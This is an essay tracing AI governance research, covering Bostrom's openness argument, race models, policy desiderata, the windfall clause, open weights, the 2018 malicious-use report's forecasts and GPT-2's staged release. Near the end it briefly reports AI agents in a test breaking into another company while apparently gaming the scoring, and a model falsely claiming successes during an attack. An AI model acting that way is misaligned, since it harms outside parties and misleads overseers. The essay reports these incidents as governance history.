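Openness about safety methods can help a leading developer finish its safety work before rivals catch up. If shared methods cut that work from six months to one, a developer with a two-month lead has time to do it. This is why Bostrom treats safety methods differently from code. He also thinks outsiders may contribute more to safety than to capabilities, because developers get plenty of evidence when a system doesn't work but can more easily fool themselves about whether it is safe.

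The argument depends on the leader using its extra time well. A developer 12 months ahead could spend all that time extending its lead, and if it is careless, openness might help a more careful rival overtake it. Bostrom's case is strongest if the leader cares about safety at least as much as its closest rivals do, which nobody can guarantee.

### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already modeled the effect of a narrow lead. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after any disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

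If the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the runner-up can win only by cutting its safety level to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level. Winning is then worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake if s is at most Δ/e, and the leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. At maximum enmity (e = 1), a lead of 0.6 gives a 40% chance of disaster and a lead of 0.1 gives a 90% chance. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk in the first case but only reduces it to 80% in the second.

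The next table applies the formulas to races with μ = 1, where the largest possible difference in ability matters as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

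Teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's ability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows a rival is close. Bostrom cites this result as a reason to be cautious about publicizing capabilities.

Openness could also increase safety in this model by reducing enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing technologies and discoveries as one way to do this. If sharing halved both the lead and the enmity, Δ/e would stay the same and so would the leader's safety level. The effect of openness therefore depends on whether it reduces enmity proportionally more than it reduces the lead.

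The percentages illustrate how the model works and aren't forecasts. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, objected that teams may need some safety for their AI to work at all, so cutting precautions wouldn't always help them win. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, asked whether races are more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, and pointed to an economic model by Johannes Hörner in which competition is most intense when the racers are far apart. He also asked how confident a leader could be about its rivals' progress, since a 12-month lead gives a developer little reassurance if it can't tell that it has one.

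### Who would control the AI

Although openness can leave less time for safety work, it may also reduce the chance that one company or small group controls the future. Bostrom quotes OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk's argument that the best defense against the misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. In *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) described disagreement among safety researchers over openness and considered the fear of concentrated power justified.

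How far openness would spread power depends on what limits AI development. If the main limit is computing power, openly shared algorithms favor the governments and companies that can afford the most computers. If it is missing ideas, openness could help small groups. Suppose development requires three more ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each, while a team of ten has a 65% chance. If nobody shares ideas, the team is about 275 times as likely as the lone researcher to find all three. If others have published two of them, the team is only 6.5 times as likely to find the third.

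Bostrom also worries about many groups having advanced AI. If someone discovered a cheap way to engineer a devastating organism that was expensive to defend against, each additional group with access would raise the chance of a release. He therefore sees some advantage in a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny or a democratic arrangement that solves the major problems of global coordination.

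Bostrom gives two reasons why people might not be safe even if openness led to many AIs, which its defenders may hope would keep one another in check. AIs built from the same public code could share the same flaw, and a balance of power among AIs need not protect people, just as competition among many humans didn't protect the other hominid species.

The overall judgment also depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the population dies each year, so people alive now have a strong reason to want the medical benefits of advanced AI soon. Someone who gives future generations equal weight has more reason to accept a delay that lowers the risk of extinction. Bostrom concludes that openness increases existential risk overall where it tightens competition, but he calls his conclusions tentative.

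### Open now, closed later

Bostrom's article does not recommend secrecy for then-current AI research. If dangerous AI is still far off, today's research will probably have spread by the time it arrives, even if a laboratory withholds it, so secrecy would gain the leader little. In slides from January 2017, Bostrom (2017) recommended "openness for now". He also recommended laying the foundations for leading groups to coordinate or pool their research, and creating the ability to withhold science and algorithms later.

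Bostrom points out a weakness in the plan to share research now and stop when AI becomes powerful. If a laboratory can stop sharing later, its openness today doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits, but a promise it can't take back would remove the option of closing. A culture of publication may also be hard to reverse, so it may be easier for a laboratory to start closed and open up later than to do the opposite.

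### Policy for a world with superintelligence

*Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), Oxford's other major policy paper of the period, is about what a good outcome would require. It assumes that machines far more capable than people could arrive this century, but doesn't argue that this is likely.

"Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach" asks how superintelligence should change the weight that each political philosophy gives to a policy, without choosing between the philosophies. For example, the weight someone should give to economic equality would depend on both the weight they give it today and the special conditions that superintelligence creates. The approach is named after vector fields because they give a direction of movement from every starting point. A socialist and a libertarian start from different places but may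 both have a reason to move in the same direction.

The resulting demands, or desiderata, fall into four groups. *Efficiency* covers making the most of what becomes possible and avoiding catastrophe. It includes conditional stabilization, which requires that the world be able to take drastic measures in time if nothing else could prevent a disaster. If a doomsday device were cheap to build, these measures might include intensive global surveillance or suppressing dangerous scientific knowledge.

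*Allocation* is about who gets the benefits. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still bear some of the risk, so in fairness she should get some of the reward. Extreme wealth would make this cheap. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that giving everyone $40,000 a year would take 5% of world output if the economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. Even a government that cared very little about distant strangers could then afford to help them, so the main thing would be to make sure that it cared at all.

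*Population* covers the creation and treatment of new minds, especially digital ones. If copies of a digital person could vote, someone in a town of 1,000 voters could win every election by making 1,001 copies of a supporter. One goal is to have coordinated rules on creating new beings before this happens. Another is to protect digital minds from mistreatment if they can suffer.

*Process* concerns how people make decisions, and one of its requirements is the ability to adapt old rules. For example, consent normally makes a deal acceptable. If an AI could persuade almost anyone to agree to anything, consent would no longer be enough, and people might need their own AI adviser before a contract could bind them.

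### Objections to the desiderata

The approach is useful only if superintelligence would push different political views in similar directions. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that if every view required its own answer, f would be just a lookup table. Some of their demands meet this condition better than others. Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, but someone who distrusts governments may think that superintelligence makes global surveillance even more dangerous, and so become less supportive of conditional stabilization.

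The demands can also conflict. Imposing global rules faster than countries can negotiate treaties may leave little room for the political participation and accountability that the same chapter discusses. Dafoe later identified a similar tension between security and autonomy, and left open which arrangements would provide stability with the least infringement on freedom.

Another criticism, from the LessWrong post *Notes on Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, is that the paper's purpose is unclear, because Bostrom and colleagues repeatedly call their list incomplete without indicating how much of what matters they think it covers. They did present the list as criteria for judging later proposals, but it gives no weights, so readers can't use it to decide whether a plan with better safety and less freedom is better than one with more freedom and worse safety.

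The argument for sharing benefits depends partly on timing. While nobody knows who will build superintelligence, most people have reason to agree to share the gains, just as they might insure a house before they know whether it will burn down. This reason weakens as some companies pull ahead and their owners begin to expect that they will be the ones paying.

### The governance agenda and the windfall clause

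Dafoe cited both papers in the research agenda he published in August 2018, when he was running Oxford's AI governance program, which had five full-time researchers at the end of that year, according to his annual report. The agenda divides the field into the technical possibilities, the politics of AI and ideal governance. Dafoe cites Bostrom's openness article where he asks how developers or states might partly or completely close AI research. He adds that if close races are more dangerous, leaders should arguably keep their capabilities from spreading. He cites the 2018 chapter for its list of desiderata and for the idea of committing to redistribute wealth before anyone knows who will hold it.

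*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe, Flynn, Dafoe and others, turned that idea into a specific proposal. A company would promise in advance to donate part of any extraordinary profits, such as those above 1% of world output. If world output were $100 trillion, the threshold would be $1 trillion. A company that earned $1.5 trillion and had promised 20% of everything above the threshold would owe $100 billion. The promise would cost little to make early, because few companies expect to earn that much. But a company that did earn it would have the money and the motive to challenge the contract.

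This line of work clearly descends from the desiderata, but because the authors overlap, it shows an idea developing within one group, not spreading beyond it. An impact case study submitted to REF 2021, the British assessment of university research, lists both papers among its underlying research. This is evidence of wider influence, but it is weaker because universities prepare these studies to demonstrate their own impact.

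### The debate over open weights

By 2023, the debate about openness was mainly about releasing a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its behavior. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, remove its safeguards or train it further, and the developer can't take them back. Elizabeth Seger and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the successor to Dafoe's program, argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that for some future models the risks of release may exceed the benefits. They proposed pursuing many of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving outside researchers controlled access.

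Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues replied to this kind of concern in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argued for judging open weights by their marginal risk, the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models or ordinary tools such as web search. If open weights raise a fraud's success rate from 10% to 11%, the marginal risk is one percentage point. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research on most kinds of misuse didn't measure this difference well enough. That is a good reason not to assume that today's open models are dangerous, but it is less useful for judging future models, whose weights nobody could recall once evidence of harm appeared.

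The debate over releasing model weights is mostly about misuse, whereas Bostrom's main concern was that openness could reduce the leading developer's lead time. The debate also drew on older norms for dual-use research and on OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. Bostrom's suggestion that it may be easier to go from closed to open than back again applies even more strongly to weights, since a developer can't undo their release. But people could reach that conclusion without reading him, because it follows from how easily files can be copied.

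Government policies on open models don't follow Bostrom's reasoning closely either, since none of the three described here depends on how far ahead the leading developer is. In July 2024 the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for the time being. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged the development of such models. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk, which it presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

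The gap between open and closed models still matters for his argument. The research organization Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the frontier on average. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in late September 2026, the best closed model scored 58, while Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its leading open-weight model. Points don't translate directly into months, and benchmarks can miss weaknesses that show up in use. But if the lag is still about three months, open models would have time to overtake closed ones during a six-month pause by every closed developer, unless open developers also slowed down or depended on closed models for their progress.

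### The 2026 arguments about pace

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and under its new policy it would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, as Semafor and Transformer reported. This is almost exactly the behavior that Bostrom predicted for a close race. It supports his premise, but it doesn't show that he influenced the company, which could have reached the same conclusion by watching its competitors.

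In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI laboratories, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to admitting evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. A company can admit evaluators without giving up much of its lead, but it could lose that lead entirely by slowing down alone. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, citing Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

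Developers have shown some restraint without an agreement, even in close competition. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the October release of a new model after internal safety tests. But two weeks is much less than the six months in Bostrom's example, and a company that postpones a public release can keep developing the model internally.

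Bostrom returned to the question of timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which considers it from the standpoint of people alive now, many of whom would die before a long delay ended. In many of his scenarios, it is best to develop a capable system quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. This develops the 2017 point about existing people. The warning about openness still applies, because a developer could pause at that point only if it had enough of a lead or its rivals agreed to wait.

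## The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) examined what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI within about five years. Enough time has passed to compare their expectations with events. Bostrom's warning about openness, by contrast, concerned a future race to build superintelligence.

### How the report was made

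The report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's FHI and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's CSER chaired it, and CFI, also at Cambridge, helped organize it. Participants included specialists in cybersecurity, drones and autonomous weapons, as well as AI safety researchers such as Stuart Armstrong and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and practical.

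Brundage, Avin and others drafted the report from the workshop notes and further research, then sent it to the participants and outside experts for comment. It appeared in February 2018 with 26 authors from 14 institutions, by Gizmodo's count in *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future*. The organizations named on it include FHI, CSER, OpenAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital rights group) and the Center for a New American Security (a defense think tank). The authors acknowledged they still disagreed about many things.

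### What counted as malicious use

Brundage and colleagues defined malicious use loosely, as any practice intended to undermine the security of a person, a group or a society. Because the definition depends on intent, it excludes accidents, such as a bank's fraud detector wrongly freezing a customer's account. It includes a thief deliberately fooling the detector, or a government using face recognition to hunt down peaceful critics.

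This definition excludes accidents, mass unemployment, and companies neglecting safety to keep up with rivals. It also excludes wars that escalate because autonomous weapons react too fast for anyone to intervene. Some workshop participants thought the biggest threat was the concentration of power in a few organizations, which the report also mostly set aside. Its authors considered these dangers important but wanted to focus on deliberate attacks using technology that already existed, at least in the laboratory, or was plausible within five years.

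### Why AI would change the threats

The framework starts from six properties of AI and works out what each would mean for attackers.

| Property | Expected consequence |
|---|---|
| AI is dual-use: the same tool can help or harm | Researchers can't prevent misuse just by avoiding harmful projects |
| It is efficient and easy to scale up | More people can afford an attack, and each can reach more victims |
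| It can exceed human abilities | Some attacks become possible that no person could carry out |
| It increases anonymity and psychological distance | Attackers are harder to identify and may feel less reluctance |
| It spreads quickly | Attackers can get new software within days or weeks |
| It has unusual weaknesses | Attackers can target the AI that other people rely on |

Brundage and colleagues concluded from these properties that AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones, and change what attacks are typically like. They expected attacks to become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. They applied this reasoning to digital security (attacks on computers), physical security (attacks on people and infrastructure), and political security (surveillance, propaganda and deception).

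Spear phishing, or fraud by personalized message, is an example of an existing threat that could expand. Suppose a fraudster spends $50 in labor to research someone and write her a convincing message, and one message in ten succeeds. The fraudster breaks even only on people who would lose at least $500. If software cuts the cost to 50 cents, anyone who would lose more than $5 becomes worth attacking. The fraudster could then attack many more people without making the messages less convincing.

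Defenders also benefit from scale, since one good spam filter can protect millions of people. Brundage and colleagues therefore didn't claim that attackers would win overall. They expected defense to prevail where a solution was visible, needed little new coordination, and suited the people who would have to pay for it. They thought protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers from hacking.

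### The recommendations

The report makes four recommendations:

1. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and limit malicious uses.
2. AI researchers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously, let it influence their priorities, and alert the relevant people when they foresee harm.
3. The field should borrow good practices from areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security.
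4. A wider range of people should take part in the discussion.

The report's high-level recommendations are so general that few people would object to them, and it is hard to say when anyone has fulfilled them. The research agenda is more specific. It covers whether developers should assess the risks of a finding before publishing it and share some results only with trusted groups. It also covers "central access", in which customers use a system over the internet without receiving the code. This lets the provider limit how fast people use the system and ban abusers, but it also concentrates power in the provider. Other ideas include secure chips and red teaming, in which friendly experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

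### How the forecasts turned out

The five-year period ended in February 2023, three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the University of Cambridge's launch announcement, co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke of five to ten years, which would extend the period to 2028. Brundage and colleagues presented their scenarios as illustrations, not definitive forecasts, and gave no probabilities. The grades below are therefore based only on whether events went in the expected direction and roughly when.

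| Claim | What the report expected | By February 2023 | By late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated phishing | Personalized fraud on a mass scale | Successful experiments, little documented crime | Documented use by criminals | Right, but late |
| AI-assisted intrusion | Faster discovery of flaws and more automated hacking | No well-documented major attack | AI did most of the work in a reported spying campaign | Right, but late |
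| Drones | Autonomous attacks by small groups, including swarms | Attacks with human pilots, one unclear military case | AI guidance common in war, mainly used by states | Partly right |
| Synthetic media | Convincing fakes and less trust in recordings | Voice fraud and crude political fakes | Large frauds, but a less clear effect on trust | Mostly right |
| Influence campaigns | Automated, personalized propaganda | Fake profile pictures and simple bots | Many campaigns, few with a large audience | Right about use, doubtful about effect |
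| Surveillance | Cheaper monitoring and suppression of dissent | In use in China and Russia | Language models added to the tools | Right, but already happening |

Much of the evidence comes from companies that make AI or sell security services. They see only part of what happens, and outsiders often can't check their reports. It can also be hard to tell whether an AI wrote a message or a piece of malicious software.

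**Phishing.** The security company ZeroFox had already shown that a program could write tweets tailored to a person's interests and get many people to click on a link. In a 2024 experiment with 101 people, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 54% clicked on a link in emails that an AI had researched and written on its own. Emails by human experts did equally well, while a generic message got 12%. In December 2024, the FBI warned that criminals were using AI for fraud, and that some foreign criminals used it to avoid language mistakes when writing to Americans. The 2018 report had suggested something close to this, that attackers might no longer need to speak their victims' language.

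In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented cyberattack that used AI. They cited a survey in which 62% of attendees at a security conference expected one within a year. Good evidence of such attacks took much longer to appear. In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described five state-linked groups using language models, mostly for tasks such as research, translation and basic coding. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organizations and had broken into a few. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80–90% of the work, although it sometimes claimed successes it hadn't achieved.

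Defensive tools have improved too. The winning program in a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, did badly against human experts. In the 2025 final of a later DARPA contest, the competing systems found 54 of 70 flaws that the organizers had planted in software and repaired 43. This supports the report's view that the same skill helps both attackers and defenders, but it doesn't show which side gains more, because many organizations are slow to install repairs.

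One scenario in the report has a cleaning robot enter a German ministry, recognize the finance minister and explode beside her. Six months after the report was published, attackers flew drones carrying explosives toward Venezuela's president, but people were piloting them. A UN panel reported in 2021 that drones capable of attacking without an operator had been present in the Libyan war, but it did not establish that they had chosen their own targets. AI guidance has since become much more common in the war in Ukraine. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that it could raise a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80%. The authors expected this technical progress and feared its use by lone attackers and small groups, but armies have used it far more than such attackers have.

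**Synthetic media.** In 2019, the head of a British energy company sent €220,000 to a fraudster who had apparently imitated his boss's voice with AI. A fake video of Ukraine's president telling his soldiers to surrender appeared in 2022 but fooled few people. In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were fakes.

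The report also warned that people would use the existence of fakes to dismiss real evidence. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely called a scandal misinformation won back some support when the scandal was reported in writing, but generally not when it was shown on video. Recordings still carried more weight in these experiments than the forecast suggested, though people may become more suspicious of video as fakes improve.

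In 2019, Facebook removed an influence network that used AI-generated faces for its fake accounts. In May 2024, OpenAI said it had stopped five covert influence campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, none of which seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using its models. The report's emphasis on personal targeting also looks doubtful. Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found in 2024 that political messages GPT-4 tailored to individual readers were no more persuasive than its general messages. A 2025 study by Hackenburg and others, with nearly 77,000 participants, found that conversations with AI did change political opinions, but that packing in information mattered more than personalization. Propagandists may therefore benefit from AI for a different reason than the report gave, if they can get people to talk to it.

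**Surveillance.** In another scenario, police arrest a man named Avinash because a prediction system flagged his angry posts and his purchase of smoke bombs. The same month the report was published, Human Rights Watch reported that police in Xinjiang were already using a system that combined personal data and flagged people for investigation. In 2019, Russian police used face recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin on the Moscow metro after he staged a peaceful protest with a cardboard figure. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that this violated his rights. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned users who appeared to be working on a tool to monitor protests for the Chinese authorities.

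### What the report missed

None of the report's scenarios involved AI helping someone make a biological weapon, which was an important omission. Brundage and colleagues discussed biology mainly as a field with useful experience of restricting dangerous research. By 2025, developers considered AI-assisted biological weapons one of the most serious forms of misuse. Anthropic added stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May of that year because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The omission is understandable because Brundage and colleagues considered only the next five years and had no general-purpose language models to test.

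The report's limited attention to sexual images made without consent is harder to excuse. It noted that face-swapped pornography had appeared in late 2017, but treated it mainly as an early sign that people would stop trusting video. Under the report's own definition, this pornography was already an attack on the security of the people shown. When the company Deeptrace counted deepfake videos online in 2019, it classified 96% of them as non-consensual pornography. The United States made publishing such images a federal crime in 2025. In January 2026, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation into the social network X after reports that people were using its Grok chatbot to undress women and children in photographs.

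*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* deliberately excluded harm without a malicious user, but AI agents have made this boundary harder to maintain. In August 2026, METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. About 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The result resembled a criminal attack, although nobody had ordered one. Deterring criminals and banning abusive customers, two of the defenses discussed in 2018, wouldn't have helped.

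### GPT-2 and staged release

The report's clearest influence on a developer came a year after publication. In February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that could write several plausible paragraphs on many subjects. OpenAI released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abuse and phishing.

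In May 2019 OpenAI adopted what it called staged release for GPT-2, publishing larger versions of the model one at a time so that people could study each before the next came out.

| Date in 2019 | Largest public version, in parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 117 million | 8% |
| May | 345 million | 23% |
| August | 774 million | 52% |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% |

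OpenAI also gave selected researchers early access to the larger versions. Researchers at the University of Texas studied how easily software could detect GPT-2's writing, and a group at the University of Oregon looked for bias. In August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months unless it changed its mind because of a partner's findings or because people misused the half-sized version. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a later review of large AI models, describes the aim as allowing time to test for bias and prepare for misuse.

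Many language researchers reacted badly. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that their two main complaints were that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it to attract publicity. He disagreed with the first, because a technically modest advance could still have large social effects. To gauge how much protection the delay would give, he estimated that training a copy in a month would take about 80 graphics processors, which he priced at around $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error.

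This calculation supported arguments both for withholding the model and for releasing it. A delay of a few months would let people prepare, just as computer security researchers give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish it. But a government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford $100,000, while many of the people who might build defenses could not. Howard concluded that he didn't know whether OpenAI should release the model.

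*OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an article in The Gradient, defended OpenAI's decision on the grounds that developers have to consider how people will use what they release. Others objected to how OpenAI had presented it. MIT Technology Review reported that Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, questioned the fanfare, while Jack Clark of OpenAI defended the value of setting a precedent.

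In August 2019, six months into the delay, two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of the full model, which they said had cost about $50,000 to train. When OpenAI released the original in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its partners at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the half-sized one. By this measure, releasing the full model added little risk.

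The lack of known misuse doesn't show whether staged release worked. The delay may have helped, GPT-2 may have been too unreliable to be much use for crime, or criminals may have used it without anyone noticing. OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

The 2018 report is strongly connected to OpenAI's handling of GPT-2's release. Brundage, Clark and Dario Amodei co-wrote both the report and the GPT-2 announcement, and two of the report's other authors commented on a draft of the announcement. Howard wrote that the report's lead author was heavily involved in the decision. OpenAI called its approach an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security practice that the report had recommended studying. However, the report hadn't proposed releasing progressively larger versions of a model, and OpenAI had already written in its April 2018 charter that it expected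 to publish less for safety reasons. The evidence suggests that some of the report's authors applied its general approach at OpenAI and worked out the method there.

### Publication norms after GPT-2

Staged release didn't become a general rule. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommended it, but that it had no standard timetable. The paper also describes how easily staged release can fail. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

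A developer that controls the release of its model can choose testers who are unlikely to embarrass it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) therefore proposed a neutral board to decide who gets early access, so that testers wouldn't fear losing access if they published unflattering results. The 2018 report did not require such independence, although it raised the question of who should be responsible for red teaming.

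In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to include a statement on the wider effects of their work. It replaced the statement with a checklist in 2021. That year, the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and nonprofits, published recommendations for responsible publication. These measures fit the 2018 report's second recommendation, but a researcher can complete a checklist without changing what she publishes. The measures also can't all be credited to the report, which dealt with deliberate misuse, because concern about bias and privacy contributed to them too.

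Central access became much more common. When OpenAI offered GPT-3 through an online service in 2020, it said that doing so would help it respond to misuse and fund its research. The 2018 report had described the same advantage for responding to misuse, but it had also noted that companies were already selling image recognition and other AI services this way. OpenAI would have had a commercial reason to choose this approach even without the report.

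### From the report to safety frameworks

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), again with Brundage and Avin as lead authors, continued the work more directly. It examined how outsiders could check a developer's safety claims instead of having to trust them. Several of its ten proposals had appeared as questions in the 2018 appendix, including red teaming, rewards for people who find flaws, secure hardware and methods of training AI on private data. The shared authors and proposals make the 2018 report's influence clear, but it was influence within the same group of researchers.

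Developers have since adopted some of these practices. OpenAI, for example, had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before its release in 2023. Brundage was working there at the time, so the report may have had some influence. But red teaming was standard in the military and in computer security long before 2018, and the report presented it as a practice to borrow from those fields.

The report's link to developers' safety frameworks is weaker. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The first two correspond roughly to the report's digital and political domains, but the other two were either minor topics in the report or outside its scope. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in 2025. Amodei and Clark later helped found Anthropic, whose first framework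 concentrated on weapons of mass destruction and autonomy. If the 2018 categories influenced that framework, they had changed a great deal by then.

Governments have also created bodies that carry out the first recommendation. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to bring technical researchers into government, then renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025 and focused it more on crime and national security. The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs and many governments support, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Brundage and colleagues had similarly separated deliberate attacks from accidents and wider social effects. But anyone sorting a technology's harms might do the same, so the resemblance does not show that the report adopted their categories, and a citation would not show it either.

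### Speculation and secrecy

The report can be criticized as speculative. Its most memorable passages are fiction, and its examples of AI-assisted hacking came from researchers testing defenses. Some of its predictions were almost certain to come true. For instance, Brundage and colleagues expected malicious use to increase as AI spread through society, just as criminals had taken up electricity and computers. Such a forecast doesn't help a government decide whether to spend money on defenses against drones or against phishing.

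The authors could reply that waiting for documented attacks would have meant waiting until people had been harmed. Events have since matched most of the general trends they predicted, and their claims about phishing and hacking were specific enough that they could have proved wrong. Still, the report would have been more useful with probabilities and dates, which would have shown readers whether the authors considered some dangers much closer than others.

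The other main criticism is that warnings about misuse encourage secrecy and give companies a respectable excuse for it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size, design and training data, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders couldn't tell how much each reason mattered. Brundage and colleagues had foreseen this problem, and wrote that developers shouldn't use misuse as an excuse when their real motive was commercial, and that those who restricted publication should explain their reasons openly. They also stressed the benefits of open research and asked only when exceptions might be justified. But they could not enforce these conditions, and a company can restrict publication without explaining why.

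In 2020, Allan Dafoe, one of the report's authors, and Toby Shevlane warned against simply importing the norms of computer security into AI, as the third recommendation might suggest. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers because the manufacturer can then repair it, but people's tendency to believe a familiar voice cannot be repaired in the same way. Delaying the release of a voice-cloning program by a few months would help only if banks and families used the time to set up other ways of checking who was calling.

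## The AI Narratives project

The AI Narratives project studied the stories people tell about intelligent machines and how those stories affect the technology. Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI) ran it with the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The malicious-use report had used short pieces of fiction, such as one about a cleaning robot that kills a minister, to make policymakers take a danger seriously. CFI's scholars wanted to know whether stories about AI generally inform or mislead people.

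The project held four workshops in Cambridge and London between May 2017 and May 2018. More than 150 people took part, including AI researchers, literary scholars, historians, journalists and politicians. Stuart Russell spoke at one of the workshops. The conclusions appeared at the end of 2018 in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*.

### From stories to regulation

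The report covers news, advertising and scientists' public statements as well as fiction. It identifies three common faults in English-language stories about AI: they usually give the machine a human body, they predict either paradise or disaster, and they are told by and about a narrow range of people. Some of the reasons are practical. Films need actors, a story in which nothing goes wrong is dull, and studios prefer to pay for films that resemble earlier successes.

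The Royal Society argued that these faults have consequences outside fiction. Inflated hopes can attract too much research money and then damage public confidence when the technology disappoints. Exaggerated fears can lead governments to regulate the wrong things, or keep people from using something helpful. Nuclear power was one of the comparisons. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter", and critics were still quoting him decades later. But some participants thought fear had also helped by making nuclear engineers take safety seriously.

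Most of the evidence for these effects came from the workshop speakers' own experience. Better evidence is hard to get. In the nuclear case, for example, there were real accidents at Windscale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, so it is difficult to separate the effect of frightening stories from that of the accidents. The report called for a large survey of how science fiction influences AI researchers.

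The project's aims were also slightly mixed. The Royal Society's press release, *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), called for more varied portrayals of AI to secure public confidence in its potential. Better stories might not secure that confidence, since people who understand a technology well may still dislike it.

The criticism of humanoid robots has held up well, because the AI systems most people now use have no bodies. The report also warned that many stories dealt with matters decades or even centuries away, and that implausible AI could distract people from present problems such as biased decisions. Its sense of timing now seems less sound. By 2026, researchers were routinely testing whether language models obey shutdown requests, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems during a test, so machines that escape control look like less of a distraction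 than they did in 2018.

### Four hopes and four fears

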